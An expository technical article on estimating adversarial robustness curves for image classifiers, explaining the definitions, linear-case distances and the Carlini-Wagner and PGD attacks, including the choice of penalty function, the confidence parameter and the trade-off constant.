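# Estimating robustness curves with the Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks

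## What does a robustness curve measure?

A robustness curve shows how easily small changes to a classifier's inputs can make it err. The horizontal axis gives the size of the change, and the height of the curve is the share of inputs on which some change of that size or smaller produces a wrong answer. Drawing the curve exactly would require knowing the distance from every input to the nearest point at which the classifier errs, which takes too much computation for most neural networks. Researchers therefore estimate this distance by running attacks, which are programs that search for a small change that causes an error, and using the size of the smallest such change found. Two common choices are the Carlini-Wagner attack and projected gradient descent (PGD).

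### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Most robustness research concerns images. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each picture is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A neural network turns this list into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes.

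An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes the classifier mislabel it, even though the correct label has not changed. No formula determines whether the correct label has changed, so researchers limit the size of the perturbation and assume that small enough changes do not affect the correct label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye, et al., 2019) states this assumption explicitly.

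A perturbation's size depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring it. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The two norms can rank the same perturbations differently. Shifting all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale, gives a perturbation with l-infinity size 0.031 and l2 size 1.74. Changing just one number from 0 to 1 gives a perturbation of size 1 in both norms. The second perturbation is about thirty times as large as the first in the l-infinity norm, but smaller in the l2 norm. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced their attack, Carlini and Wagner (2016) do not claim that any such norm perfectly measures what people see as similar.

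The attacks also assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. The attacker can then compute gradients, which show how each logit responds to a slight change in each pixel. A real adversary may know less, but the assumption is right for measurement because the aim is to learn the worst that a perturbation of a given size can do, whether or not a real adversary could find it.

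### A distribution of distances

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed treating robustness as a function of the radius. The radius, written ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, state the definition for any distance function d. For a classifier f, and inputs x with right labels y that follow a distribution P, the curve is the graph of

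$$R(\varepsilon) = P\big(\{(x,y) : \text{there is an } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x') \ne y\}\big).$$

R(ε) is the robust error at radius ε. At ε = 0, the only possible x′ is x itself, so the curve starts at the classifier's ordinary error rate. It never decreases as ε grows, because a perturbation that fits within one radius also fits within every larger one.

The same curve has a second description, and the attacks work with that one. Let D(x, y) be the distance from x to the nearest point that f labels as something other than y. For a correctly classified input, D is the distance to the decision boundary, which is also the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation. For an input that f already gets wrong, D is zero, because no change is necessary. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a classifier with 80% accuracy: an attacker who may aim for any wrong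 label needs a change of 0 in 20% of cases. Leaving aside ties exactly on the boundary,

$$R(\varepsilon) = P(D \le \varepsilon),$$

which is the cumulative distribution function of D. To draw the curve for a test set of n inputs, one finds the n distances, sorts them, and moves up by 1/n at each.

The curve also gives the median and mean distances. The median is the radius at which the curve passes 50%, and *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) reports it this way. The mean is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1. Many papers plot robust accuracy, which is one minus robust error. This flips the curve vertically, so the mean distance is the area under it.

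Papers differ in how they treat inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any perturbation. Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which ignores the correct labels and counts every input with a point within ε that the classifier labels differently. This curve starts at zero. The margin and robustness curves nearly coincide for an accurate classifier, but differ considerably for one that misclassifies a third of its inputs. Readers comparing curves from two papers should therefore check first where each curve starts.

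The idea predates the name "robustness curve". In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) defined the "adversarial frequency" of a network as the probability that the distance to a change of label is at most ε. This is a margin curve under another name, and they plotted it for several networks. Biggio and Roli's survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) draws "security evaluation curves" of accuracy against attack strength. Šircelj and Skočaj proposed a similar curve in *Accuracy-perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*. Some definitions include a particular attack. The 2018 paper on Lipschitz regularization defines its "error curve" for a model and a given attack, as does *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which ran 15 attacks against 16 defended models. The curve defined by Göpfert and colleagues depends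 only on the classifier and the data, so any result obtained with an attack is an estimate of it.

### The linear case, where the answer is exact

For one kind of classifier the distances need no search. A linear classifier with two classes computes a score s = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and answers according to the sign of s. To reach the boundary, a perturbation δ has to bring the score to zero, so w·δ must equal −s. Hölder's inequality limits how much any δ of a given size can achieve:

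$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \|\delta\|_p\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The norm with index q is called the dual of the norm with index p. The l2 norm is its own dual. The dual of l-infinity is the l1 norm, the sum of absolute values. Rearranging shows that no perturbation smaller than |s| divided by the dual norm of w can reach the boundary. Risse and colleagues also write down a perturbation of exactly that size which does reach it, so

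$$D = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q}$$

for every input that the classifier gets right.

For example, a linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and b = −3 gives the point (0.6, 0.55) a score of 1.8 + 2.2 − 3 = 1. The l2 norm of the weights is 5, so the l2 distance to the decision boundary is 1/5 = 0.2, and the smallest perturbation subtracts (0.12, 0.16), which is parallel to the weights. The l1 norm of the weights is 7, so the l-infinity distance is 1/7, about 0.143, and the smallest perturbation lowers both coordinates by that amount. Once the first coordinate has moved, moving the second by the same amount does not increase the perturbation's l-infinity size, so the best perturbation moves every coordinate with a nonzero weight to the limit.

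Five inputs whose right label is "positive" are enough for a small curve:

| Score | l2 distance | l-infinity distance | Robust error from that radius on |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (already wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.143 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.8 |
| 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.500 | 1.0 |

The two curves have the same steps at the same heights and differ only in horizontal scale, by a factor of 7/5. Göpfert and colleagues prove that, for every linear classifier, changing the norm only rescales the curve horizontally. The factor can be large, so a radius can't be interpreted without knowing the norm. If all 3,072 weights of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 had the same magnitude, the factor would be the square root of 3,072, about 55, and an input at l2 distance 0.5 would be at l-infinity distance 0.009, or 2.3/255.

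The calculation is only slightly harder with more than two classes. *DeepFool* (2015), best known as an attack on neural networks, starts with linear classifiers. In that case, the predicted class's region has flat sides, one for each other class, and the minimal l2 perturbation projects the input onto the nearest side.

When the decision boundary is curved, the l2 and l-infinity robustness curves are no longer simply related. Göpfert and colleagues place points around a parabola so that each lies at l2 distance exactly 1 from it. The l2 curve jumps from zero to one at radius 1, but the l-infinity curve for the same classifier and points climbs in steps, because the l-infinity distance depends on how the boundary is tilted near each point. For every classifier, the l-infinity curve still lies on or above the l2 curve at any radius, because a perturbation's l-infinity size never exceeds its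 l2 size.

Deep networks have no such formula. Bastani and colleagues wrote the exact distance for a common type of network as a system of constraints. They found the full system intractable because each unit in the network adds an either-or choice, so they searched only the region around the input where the network behaves linearly.

### Why one radius is not enough

When Risse and colleagues wrote, most of the field took the shortcut of reporting robust error at a fixed radius. They reviewed 22 publications on adversarial robustness from leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020). Twelve gave results for a single radius, five used at least two, and five examined a range of radii extensively. Three of those last five studied randomized smoothing, which yields a guaranteed radius for each input as a by-product, and a fourth derived its error bound from learning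 theory. Only the fifth gave a full empirical analysis that did not rely on randomization. Certain radii had become customary, such as 0.1 and 0.3 on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all in the l-infinity norm. Risse and colleagues knew of no published reason for these choices.

Their toy example shows that the choice of radius can change which classifier appears more robust. Two classifiers separate the same data perfectly, one with a smooth boundary and one with a wavy boundary. At radius ε, the smooth classifier has a robust error of 0.5 and the wavy one has 0. At radius 2ε, the smooth classifier's robust error is still 0.5, but the wavy one's is 1.

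Testing at several radii does not remove the difficulty in principle either. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of radii with no member in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier has the lower robust error at every radius in one set and the higher at every radius in the other. The construction needs only points on a line. For the sets {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the first classifier can switch from label 0 to label 1 at −4 and the second at +4. All the points of class 0 lie to the left of −4 and all the points of class 1 to the right of +4, so both classifiers are perfect on unperturbed data. Perturbations up to radius 4 can then cause errors only on class 0 for the first classifier and only on class 1 for the second. Class 0 has a weight of 2/7 at distance 1.5 from the first classifier's boundary and another 2/7 at distance 3.5.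 Class 1 has a weight of 1/7 at distance 0.5 from the second classifier's boundary and 2/7 at distance 2.5. At radii 1, 2, 3 and 4, the robust error is 0, 2/7, 2/7 and 4/7 for the first classifier and 1/7, 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7 for the second, so the first has the lower error at radii 1 and 3 and the higher at 2 and 4.

Such data are contrived, and the theorem alone would not worry anyone who works with photographs. So Risse and colleagues measured models that other researchers had published. All shared one small architecture, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and differed in how their makers had trained them. On the CIFAR-10 test set the robust errors in l-infinity were these:

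| Training method | Radius 1/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margin regularization + adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training means training on inputs that an attack has perturbed. Training with a robust loss minimizes a provable upper limit on the damage a perturbation can do, and margin regularization pushes the decision boundary away from the training points. At a radius of 1/255, the adversarially trained model is the best of the five. At 4/255, the model with the robust loss beats it by 11 points, and at 8/255 adversarial training comes last among the four defences. All three radii are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 use, so an author could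 support either adversarial training or the robust loss by reporting an accurate result at a single radius.

The choice of norm makes the problem worse. Risse and colleagues compared a model regularized for l2 robustness with one regularized for several norms. The first did better at the usual l-infinity radius of 2/255 and the second at the usual l2 radius of 0.1, although the curves under the two norms looked much alike. They also found that on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, the l-infinity curve of a margin-regularized model bends near 0.1, the radius it was trained for, possibly because training pushed the boundary just beyond the test radius. If so, a single measurement at 0.1 would give the model a good score without showing how close the boundary is to that radius.

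These networks are small and date from 2018 to 2020. Larger and newer models show the same instability, though less dramatically in l-infinity. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 defended models on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, which contains larger photographs, at ten radii each. Under l2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places across the range. Under l-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. In one pair whose curves cross, the first model was trained against l-infinity perturbations and the second against three norms at once. At the customary l2 radius of 0.5, the first has a robust accuracy of about 70% and the second 59%, but the second leads at larger radii. Some reordering is expected because the pool mixes models trained against different norms. Under l-infinity, the norm most of the models were trained against,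 Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair that changed order beyond the customary radius.

A robustness curve does not show which radii matter. It assumes that perturbations leave the correct label unchanged, which stops being true at some radius. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest l-infinity distance between images of different classes is 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. They treat these distances as the radii from which any classifier has to give up accuracy or robustness. The conflict actually starts at half these distances, because the midpoint between two such images can have only one label. The customary radius of 8/255, or 0.031, is far below half the distance for CIFAR-10 and barely below it for the traffic signs.

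### An attack can only overestimate a distance

Everything above treats the distances as known. For a deep network, an attack supplies them, and its errors run in one direction. A successful attack ends with a particular point that the classifier mislabels. That point is one of the candidates among which D picks the nearest, so its distance from the input, call it D̂, is at least D. If the attack finds nothing, D̂ counts as infinite and the inequality still holds. Any input with D̂ ≤ ε therefore also has D ≤ ε, and

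$$\hat R(\varepsilon) = P(\hat D \le \varepsilon) \;\le\; P(D \le \varepsilon) = R(\varepsilon)$$

at every radius. The estimated robust error lies on or below the true curve. At radius zero the two agree, since finding the inputs that are wrong from the start takes no attack. A better attack can raise the estimate and can never carry it past the truth. The inequality concerns the inputs actually tested; how well a few hundred or a few thousand of them represent the rest is a separate matter of sampling.

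In papers that plot robust accuracy, the attack instead gives an upper bound. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended models, describes its robust accuracy figures as upper bounds. It contrasts them with certified methods, which prove that no adversarial perturbation exists within a given radius and so give a lower bound on robust accuracy, often far below the true value.

The lower bound from an attack can be far below the true rate. Bastani and colleagues tested one MNIST network at an l-infinity radius of 20 brightness levels out of 255. An earlier search method found a change of label within that radius for 1.32% of the test images, and their own method found one for 7.15%. Both figures are valid lower bounds, but the first is of little use. Comparisons between networks can be unreliable even when every figure is known to be a lower bound. Bastani and colleagues also fine-tuned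 one version of the network on adversarial examples from the earlier method and another on examples from their own. The first version looked slightly better when measured with the earlier method (0.99% against 1.12%) but clearly worse when measured with the stronger one (6.97% against 5.03%).

The crossing on CIFAR-10 is open to the same doubt, since every entry in the table of Risse and colleagues is a lower bound. If the order of the two models at 1/255 is wrong, the attack missed at least 5 percentage points more on the adversarially trained model than on the one trained with the robust loss. If the order at 8/255 is wrong, it missed at least 19 points more on the robust-loss model. A 19-point difference is hard to believe for such a small network, though the curves alone cannot rule it out.

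Risse and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack for the l2 curves and PGD for the l-infinity curves, both from Foolbox, a software library of attacks. They doubled the number of search steps for Carlini-Wagner and kept the library's standard settings for PGD. This pairing follows Carlini and colleagues, who recommend each attack as a starting point for its norm but warn that no attack is the strongest against every model. Carlini-Wagner is a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, so a single run per input yields a distance. PGD is a fixed-budget attack, which searches for any successful perturbation within a given radius, so finding a distance requires repeating it at different radii.

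## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the nearest adversarial example?

The distance from an image to the decision boundary is the solution of a minimisation problem. For an image x and a wrong label t, the task is to find the perturbation δ that solves

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)=t,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n,$$

where C is the label that the classifier gives and n is the number of pixel values. The second condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this for every wrong label and taking the smallest answer gives D, the distance that the robustness curve needs. The difficulty lies in the first condition. Optimisation methods for large problems follow gradients, and a label has no useful gradient, because it stays constant as the pixels change and then jumps.

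Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posed the problem in this form and called its exact solution hard. As an approximation, they minimised

$$c\,\|\delta\| + \text{loss}(x+\delta,\,t)$$

within the pixel limits. Here the loss is a measure of how far the network is from answering t, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of t. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from recent gradients and has a version that accepts limits on the variables. They repeated the minimisation for different values of c. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but the loss of a neural network is not.

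Carlini and Wagner kept this structure but changed nearly all of its parts. They also moved the constant c from the perturbation-size term to the misclassification term, so a large c favours misclassification in their attack, whereas it favours a small perturbation in the older one.

### From a label to a penalty

The first change is to the loss. Carlini and Wagner looked for a function f that is zero or negative when the classifier answers t and positive otherwise. The one they settled on compares logits:

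$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\Big).$$

Z_i is the logit of class i. If the logits are (5, 3, 1) and the target is the second class, the penalty is 5 − 3 = 2, and its gradient shows how to raise the second logit relative to the first. If the logits become (3.9, 4.1, 1), the classifier predicts the target class, and the penalty and its gradient are zero.

Adding the penalty to the squared distance gives the quantity to minimise:

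$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta).$$

Squaring the distance makes it differentiable at δ = 0 without changing which perturbation is smallest. Every changed pixel contributes to the gradient of the squared distance, whereas only the largest change contributes to the gradient of the l-infinity norm, so Carlini and Wagner had to build a separate attack for that norm.

The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) shows why the cut-off at zero is useful. One of its inputs has score 1 and lies at l2 distance 0.2 from the boundary. With two classes, the score can serve as the gap between the logits, and the best perturbation points straight at the boundary. At distance a in that direction, the objective is

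$$a^2 + c\,\max(1-5a,\;0).$$

For c below 0.08, the minimum lies at a = 2.5c, short of the boundary, and the attack fails. For c of 0.08 or more, the minimum is at a = 0.2, exactly on the boundary. The weight c therefore has to be large enough, but its exact value does not matter in the linear case. It matters more in a deep network, so an outer search tries several values.

### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

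A gradient step can push a pixel below black or above white. Carlini and Wagner tried three remedies. The first, projection, clips the image back into range after every step. This can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, because clipping changes the image without correcting the momentum. The second lets the variables go out of range and clips only the copy that enters f. Once a variable is far out of range, its gradient in f is zero, so f's gradient can't move it back.

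The third remedy, which became part of the attack, is a change of variables. Each pixel value is written as a function of a new variable w:

$$x' = \tfrac12\,(\tanh w + 1).$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so any real w gives a pixel value between 0 and 1 and no limits remain to enforce. The complete problem is now

$$\min_w\; \Big\|\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)-x\Big\|_2^2 + c\, f\Big(\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)\Big).$$

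*Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) adapts the attack to an unusual network layer but starts from the same objective and change of variables.

### One run of the attack

With the limits gone, any gradient method will do. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, descent with momentum, and Adam, an optimiser that scales each variable's step by the recent size of its gradients. All three gave solutions of the same quality, but Adam got there nearly ten times faster. In the code that Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, wrote for the attack, a run for one image goes as follows:

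1. Convert the image to the variable w and start from zero perturbation.
2. Compute the perturbed image, its logits and the objective, and take an Adam step.
3. If the perturbed image has the wanted label and is closer to the original than any earlier success, store it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 10,000 times, then reset Adam and start again from the original image with another c.

When the search ends, the stored image is the closest adversarial example found over all iterations and all values of c. Its distance from the original image is the estimate D̂.

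The third step matters because the search may end on either side of the boundary. Once the label has changed, the penalty is zero and only the distance term acts, as the reimplementation by Baidu (2019) makes explicit by setting the penalty's gradient to zero. The image then moves back towards the original until the label reverts and the penalty pushes it out again. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* gives a two-variable example of how the search can stall near a line where the gradient changes abruptly. One component of the gradient alternates between 2 and −2.2 and is much larger than the other, so the steps go back and forth across the line and make little progress along it.

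### Why the confidence parameter is zero

The published penalty has one more parameter, κ (kappa), which sets how decisively the network must err:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

This equals the penalty above when κ = 0. If κ is positive, the penalty keeps falling until the target's logit exceeds all others by κ. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) writes the same function with κ added inside the maximum and zero as the floor, which shifts its value by a constant but does not change its gradients.

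An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, and Carlini and Wagner found that it does so more reliably when the first network misclassifies it by a wide margin. In their test with two MNIST networks, the share of examples that also fooled the second network rose steadily with the confidence parameter κ up to κ = 20, where it was near 100%.

Using a positive κ to measure distance is an error because the attack then overestimates the distance. In the linear example, the attack with κ = 1 must bring the score from 1 to −1, which takes a perturbation of 2/5 = 0.4, twice the true distance. The size of the error also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten leaves its predictions unchanged, but reaching a lead of 1 then takes only a tenth as much movement past the boundary. Two networks with identical boundaries but different logit scales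 would therefore get different curves. Both Carlini's code and Foolbox set κ to zero by default, so the error arises only if a user changes the setting.

### One wrong label or any wrong label

So far the attack has aimed at a chosen label t. The robustness curve counts any wrong label, and there are two ways to get from one to the other. The thorough way is to run the attack once for each wrong label and keep the closest result, which takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10. The quick way is an untargeted attack, a single run with a penalty that asks only for the right label y to lose its lead:

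$$f(x') = \max\Big(Z_y(x') - \max_{i\ne y} Z_i(x'),\; 0\Big).$$

Carlini and Wagner regard the untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every target. The lower accuracy may be due to the inner maximum: of the wrong classes, only the one with the highest logit affects the gradient at each step. If that class has a distant boundary, the descent may keep moving toward it and never reach a nearer boundary with a class whose logit started lower. Running the attack separately for each target avoids this problem, although each run can still fail in other ways.

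Aiming at one random label tends to overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found a mean distance of 1.36 to the closest target, 1.76 to a random one and 2.60 to the farthest. On CIFAR-10 the three figures were 0.17, 0.33 and 0.51. An attack with random targets would nearly double the mean distance on CIFAR-10 and make the network look far more robust than it is. Users can easily make this mistake because Carlini's code runs in targeted mode unless they switch it off.

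Nicolae and colleagues allow the label y to be either the correct label or the network's own prediction, and Baidu's code uses the prediction. Using the prediction as y gives the margin curve instead of the robustness curve.

### Seven penalties compared

Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates for f, each with the three ways of handling pixel limits, on 1,000 random instances, and the logit penalty performed best. In the version published in 2017, the logit penalty with the change of variables reached a mean distance of 1.94 to the closest target. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, reached 2.46, which is 27% more.

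The first version of the paper, from 2016, has an earlier run of the same contest, with penalties that push away from the right label instead of towards a target. For each combination, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and took 10,000 Adam steps at each. The mean l2 distances were these:

| Penalty | Change of variables | Clipping inside f | Projection | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
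| Cross-entropy | 2.03 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 100% |
| Gap in probability, cut off at zero | 1.34 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 78–79% |
| Gap in probability, smooth cut-off | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.25 | 53–54% |
| Right label's probability above 0.5, cut off at zero | 1.58 | 1.40 | 1.43 | 73–74% |
| Logarithm of the other labels' probability | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Gap in logits, cut off at zero | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 100% |
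| Gap in logits, smooth cut-off | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 100% |

The two versions report different distances for what looks like the same method, so comparisons are safe only within a version.

Three penalties in the table fail on a fifth to a half of the instances. All three use probabilities directly, and the softmax function makes probabilities almost flat where a network is confident. When one logit leads by 20, the other class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the gradient is about as small. (The same flatness protected a defence called defensive distillation from earlier attacks.) The penalty in the fifth row takes a logarithm, which undoes the flattening. For a confident network, this penalty is roughly the gap in logits minus a constant, which explains why it does as well as the two logit penalties.

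Cross-entropy also contains a logarithm, and attacks that use it always succeed, but they find distant examples. Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that a penalty with a cut-off is flat once the label has changed, while cross-entropy can keep falling as the image moves away from the original. In the untargeted form, cross-entropy has no lower limit, so the descent can continue to move further away to make the error more confident.

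In the linear example with c = 0.16, cross-entropy puts the minimum exactly on the boundary, at 0.2. With c = 1.6, the logit penalty still gives 0.2, but the minimum moves out to 0.56 for targeted cross-entropy and, if the coordinates are unbounded, to 4 for untargeted cross-entropy. A fine enough search over c would find the good value in this example, and keeping the closest adversarial example found during the search also helps. That is probably why the loss in practice is 27% rather than several-fold.

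The comparison has no clear winner. With a standard deviation of about 0.4 over 1,000 instances, the difference between 1.11 and 1.13 is about the size of the sampling error. The method of handling pixel limits also makes little difference for the good penalties. The comparison does clearly show that using cross-entropy instead of a logit gap in this kind of search overestimates distances. In the talk presenting the paper, Carlini and Wagner said that the choice of loss function is important.

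### Against the older attacks

In 2015, *DeepFool* achieved the best l2 distances. It approximates the network near the current image with a linear classifier, projects the image onto that classifier's nearest decision boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. It enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across the network's boundary. *DeepFool* reported slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS in far less time, and proposed measuring a network's robustness by the average ratio of the perturbation's l2 norm to the image's.

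In the 2017 comparison, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool both succeeded on every image, so their success rates were identical, but the Carlini-Wagner attack found closer adversarial examples. On the first 1,000 test images, the mean distance to the closest target was 1.36 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 2.11 for DeepFool on MNIST, and 0.17 and 0.85 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the distances were 0.32 and 0.91. A robustness curve computed with DeepFool for the CIFAR-10 network would therefore lie much too far to the right.

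DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes and does not then try to reduce the perturbation. The *DeepFool* paper describes the method as greedy, with no guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner attack spends most of its steps after the first success, moving the image along the boundary towards a point closer to the original. These steps take time, and Carlini and Wagner put their attack at 10 to 100 times slower than earlier l2 attacks.

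Carlini and Wagner also compared their attack with L-BFGS in 2016, using random targets. The mean distances were 1.51 for their attack and 3.24 for L-BFGS on MNIST, 0.31 and 3.13 on CIFAR-10, and 0.37 and 0.80 on ImageNet. L-BFGS failed on 17% of the CIFAR-10 images and 18% of the ImageNet images. These gaps may be overstated, because Carlini and Wagner wrote their own versions of both rival attacks, and an attack can do badly if it is poorly tuned. The smaller distances are still the better estimates, because an attack can only overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

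These scores are dated, and they were measured on undefended networks. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reported comparable l2 distances in far fewer iterations.

### Where the search falls short

Gradient descent can stop at a local minimum, a point that is better than those around it but not the best overall. Carlini and Wagner therefore restarted it from random points within a ball around the original image. The ball's radius was the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the 2016 version, restarts lowered the mean distance by 12%, so a single start had overestimated the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example by at least about 14%.

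Carlini's code does not include the restarts. Every search begins at the original image, and the searches differ only in the value of c. Foolbox has no setting for restarts either, so users have to add them themselves. A published l2 curve that mentions only "the Carlini-Wagner attack" was probably computed without them.

The change of variables has a cost of its own. By the chain rule, the gradient for w is the gradient for the pixel multiplied by

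$$\frac{dx'}{dw} = 2x'(1-x').$$

This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99. For pure black or white it would be zero and w would be infinite, so Carlini's code first shrinks the pixel range very slightly. A white pixel then starts at about w = 7.6, where the factor is 5 × 10⁻⁷, a million times smaller than for mid-grey. Adam offsets much of this, since it divides steps by the size of recent gradients. But w must still fall from 7.6 to 2.3 to darken the pixel to 0.99, which can take a few hundred steps at Carlini's step size of 0.01.

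A run of 10,000 steps is long enough to handle this, and the table above shows no penalty for the change of variables with a good loss. It is more likely to be a problem in shorter runs, such as Baidu's default of 1,000 steps of half the size, and on MNIST, where most of each image is pure black. Carlini (2016) notes in *nn robust attacks*, the repository that accompanies the paper, that changing each setting one way makes the attack stronger and changing it the other way makes it faster. For a robustness curve, the faster settings produce distances that are too large.

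Finally, the attack treats pixel values as continuous, but image files store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded the result to whole values. If rounding undid the misclassification, they could search for a nearby valid image by changing one pixel value at a time. They judged success only after rounding.

How much rounding matters depends on how thinly the perturbation is spread. Spread evenly, a perturbation of size 1.36 on MNIST changes each pixel by 12 brightness levels, and rounding hardly affects it. A perturbation of size 0.32 on a 299 × 299 colour image, the size their ImageNet network takes, changes each value by only 0.16 of a level, and rounding would erase it. Actual perturbations are uneven, so some of the change survives. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) measured the effect. On ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner attack reached clearly lower distances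 and stopped failing when it could output fractional values, while large perturbations were almost the same with or without rounding.

Carlini's code also omits rounding, so it measures distances to images with fractional pixel values. This fits the robustness curve as Risse and colleagues define it if the set of permitted inputs is continuous. If the curve covers only images that an ordinary file can store, an unrounded adversarial example no longer guarantees that D̂ is at least D, because the nearest valid adversarial image may be farther away than the fractional one. The attack then has to round each result and check its label again before counting the distance.

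## How is the trade-off constant chosen, and how much depends on it?

The constant c is the weight of the misclassification penalty. If c is too small, the objective is lowest close to the original image, where the model still classifies the image correctly, so the attack fails. If c is too large, the search moves toward the decision boundary almost regardless of distance and often ends with a larger perturbation than necessary.

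### How wide is the range of good values?

Carlini and Wagner measured the effect of c in the 2017 version of their paper by running the attack on MNIST with values from 0.01 to 100, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but at these higher values the adversarial examples it found were farther from the original images. The good values of c for this undefended network therefore spanned about a factor of ten.

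Carlini and Wagner advise using the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the shortest that the same attack found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. These percentages leave out errors that occur at every c, such as when all the runs get stuck in a local minimum. An overestimate of 5% moves one step of the robustness curve 5% to the right. That is much less than the 27% they lost on average by using cross-entropy, but for 2% of the inputs the overestimate was more than 30%.

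### A one-dimensional example

In the earlier linear example, c had to be at least 0.08. More generally, if the right label leads by a logit gap of m, and the gap shrinks by g for each unit of distance d travelled towards the boundary, the attack minimises

$$d^2 + c\,\max(m - g\,d,\;0).$$

Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is 2d − cg, which is zero at d = cg/2. If that point lies short of the boundary, the search settles there and fails. The boundary is at d = m/g, so the attack succeeds only if

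$$c \;\ge\; \frac{2m}{g^2},$$

and the minimum is then at exactly d = m/g. With m = 2 and g = 4, the threshold is 0.25, and the minimum is at distance 0.5 for c = 0.25 and for c = 25,000 alike.

The straight-line model approximates real networks fairly well. For the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from each image to its adversarial example and found that the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

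If D is the distance m/g, the threshold is 2D/g, or 2D²/m. For a given gap, an image twice as far from the boundary needs a c four times as large. The threshold also depends on the scale of the logits, because dividing them all by 100 divides m and g by 100 and so multiplies the threshold by 100. A value of c that works well on one network can therefore fail on every image when used on another network.

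### Why a large constant lengthens the perturbation

Part of the linear result holds for any network. If the minimal adversarial perturbation is the lowest point of the objective at some value of c, it is also the lowest point at every larger c. Raising c leaves the objective unchanged at that point, because the penalty there is zero, and can't lower it anywhere else, because the penalty is never negative. So if a larger c gives a longer perturbation, gradient descent must have failed to reach the lowest point.

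One reason is that a curved boundary can create several local minima. According to Carlini and Wagner, a large c makes the first steps too greedy. These steps follow whichever direction reduces the penalty fastest, even if the boundary is far away in that direction. A c just above the threshold balances the two terms, so distance affects the path from early on.

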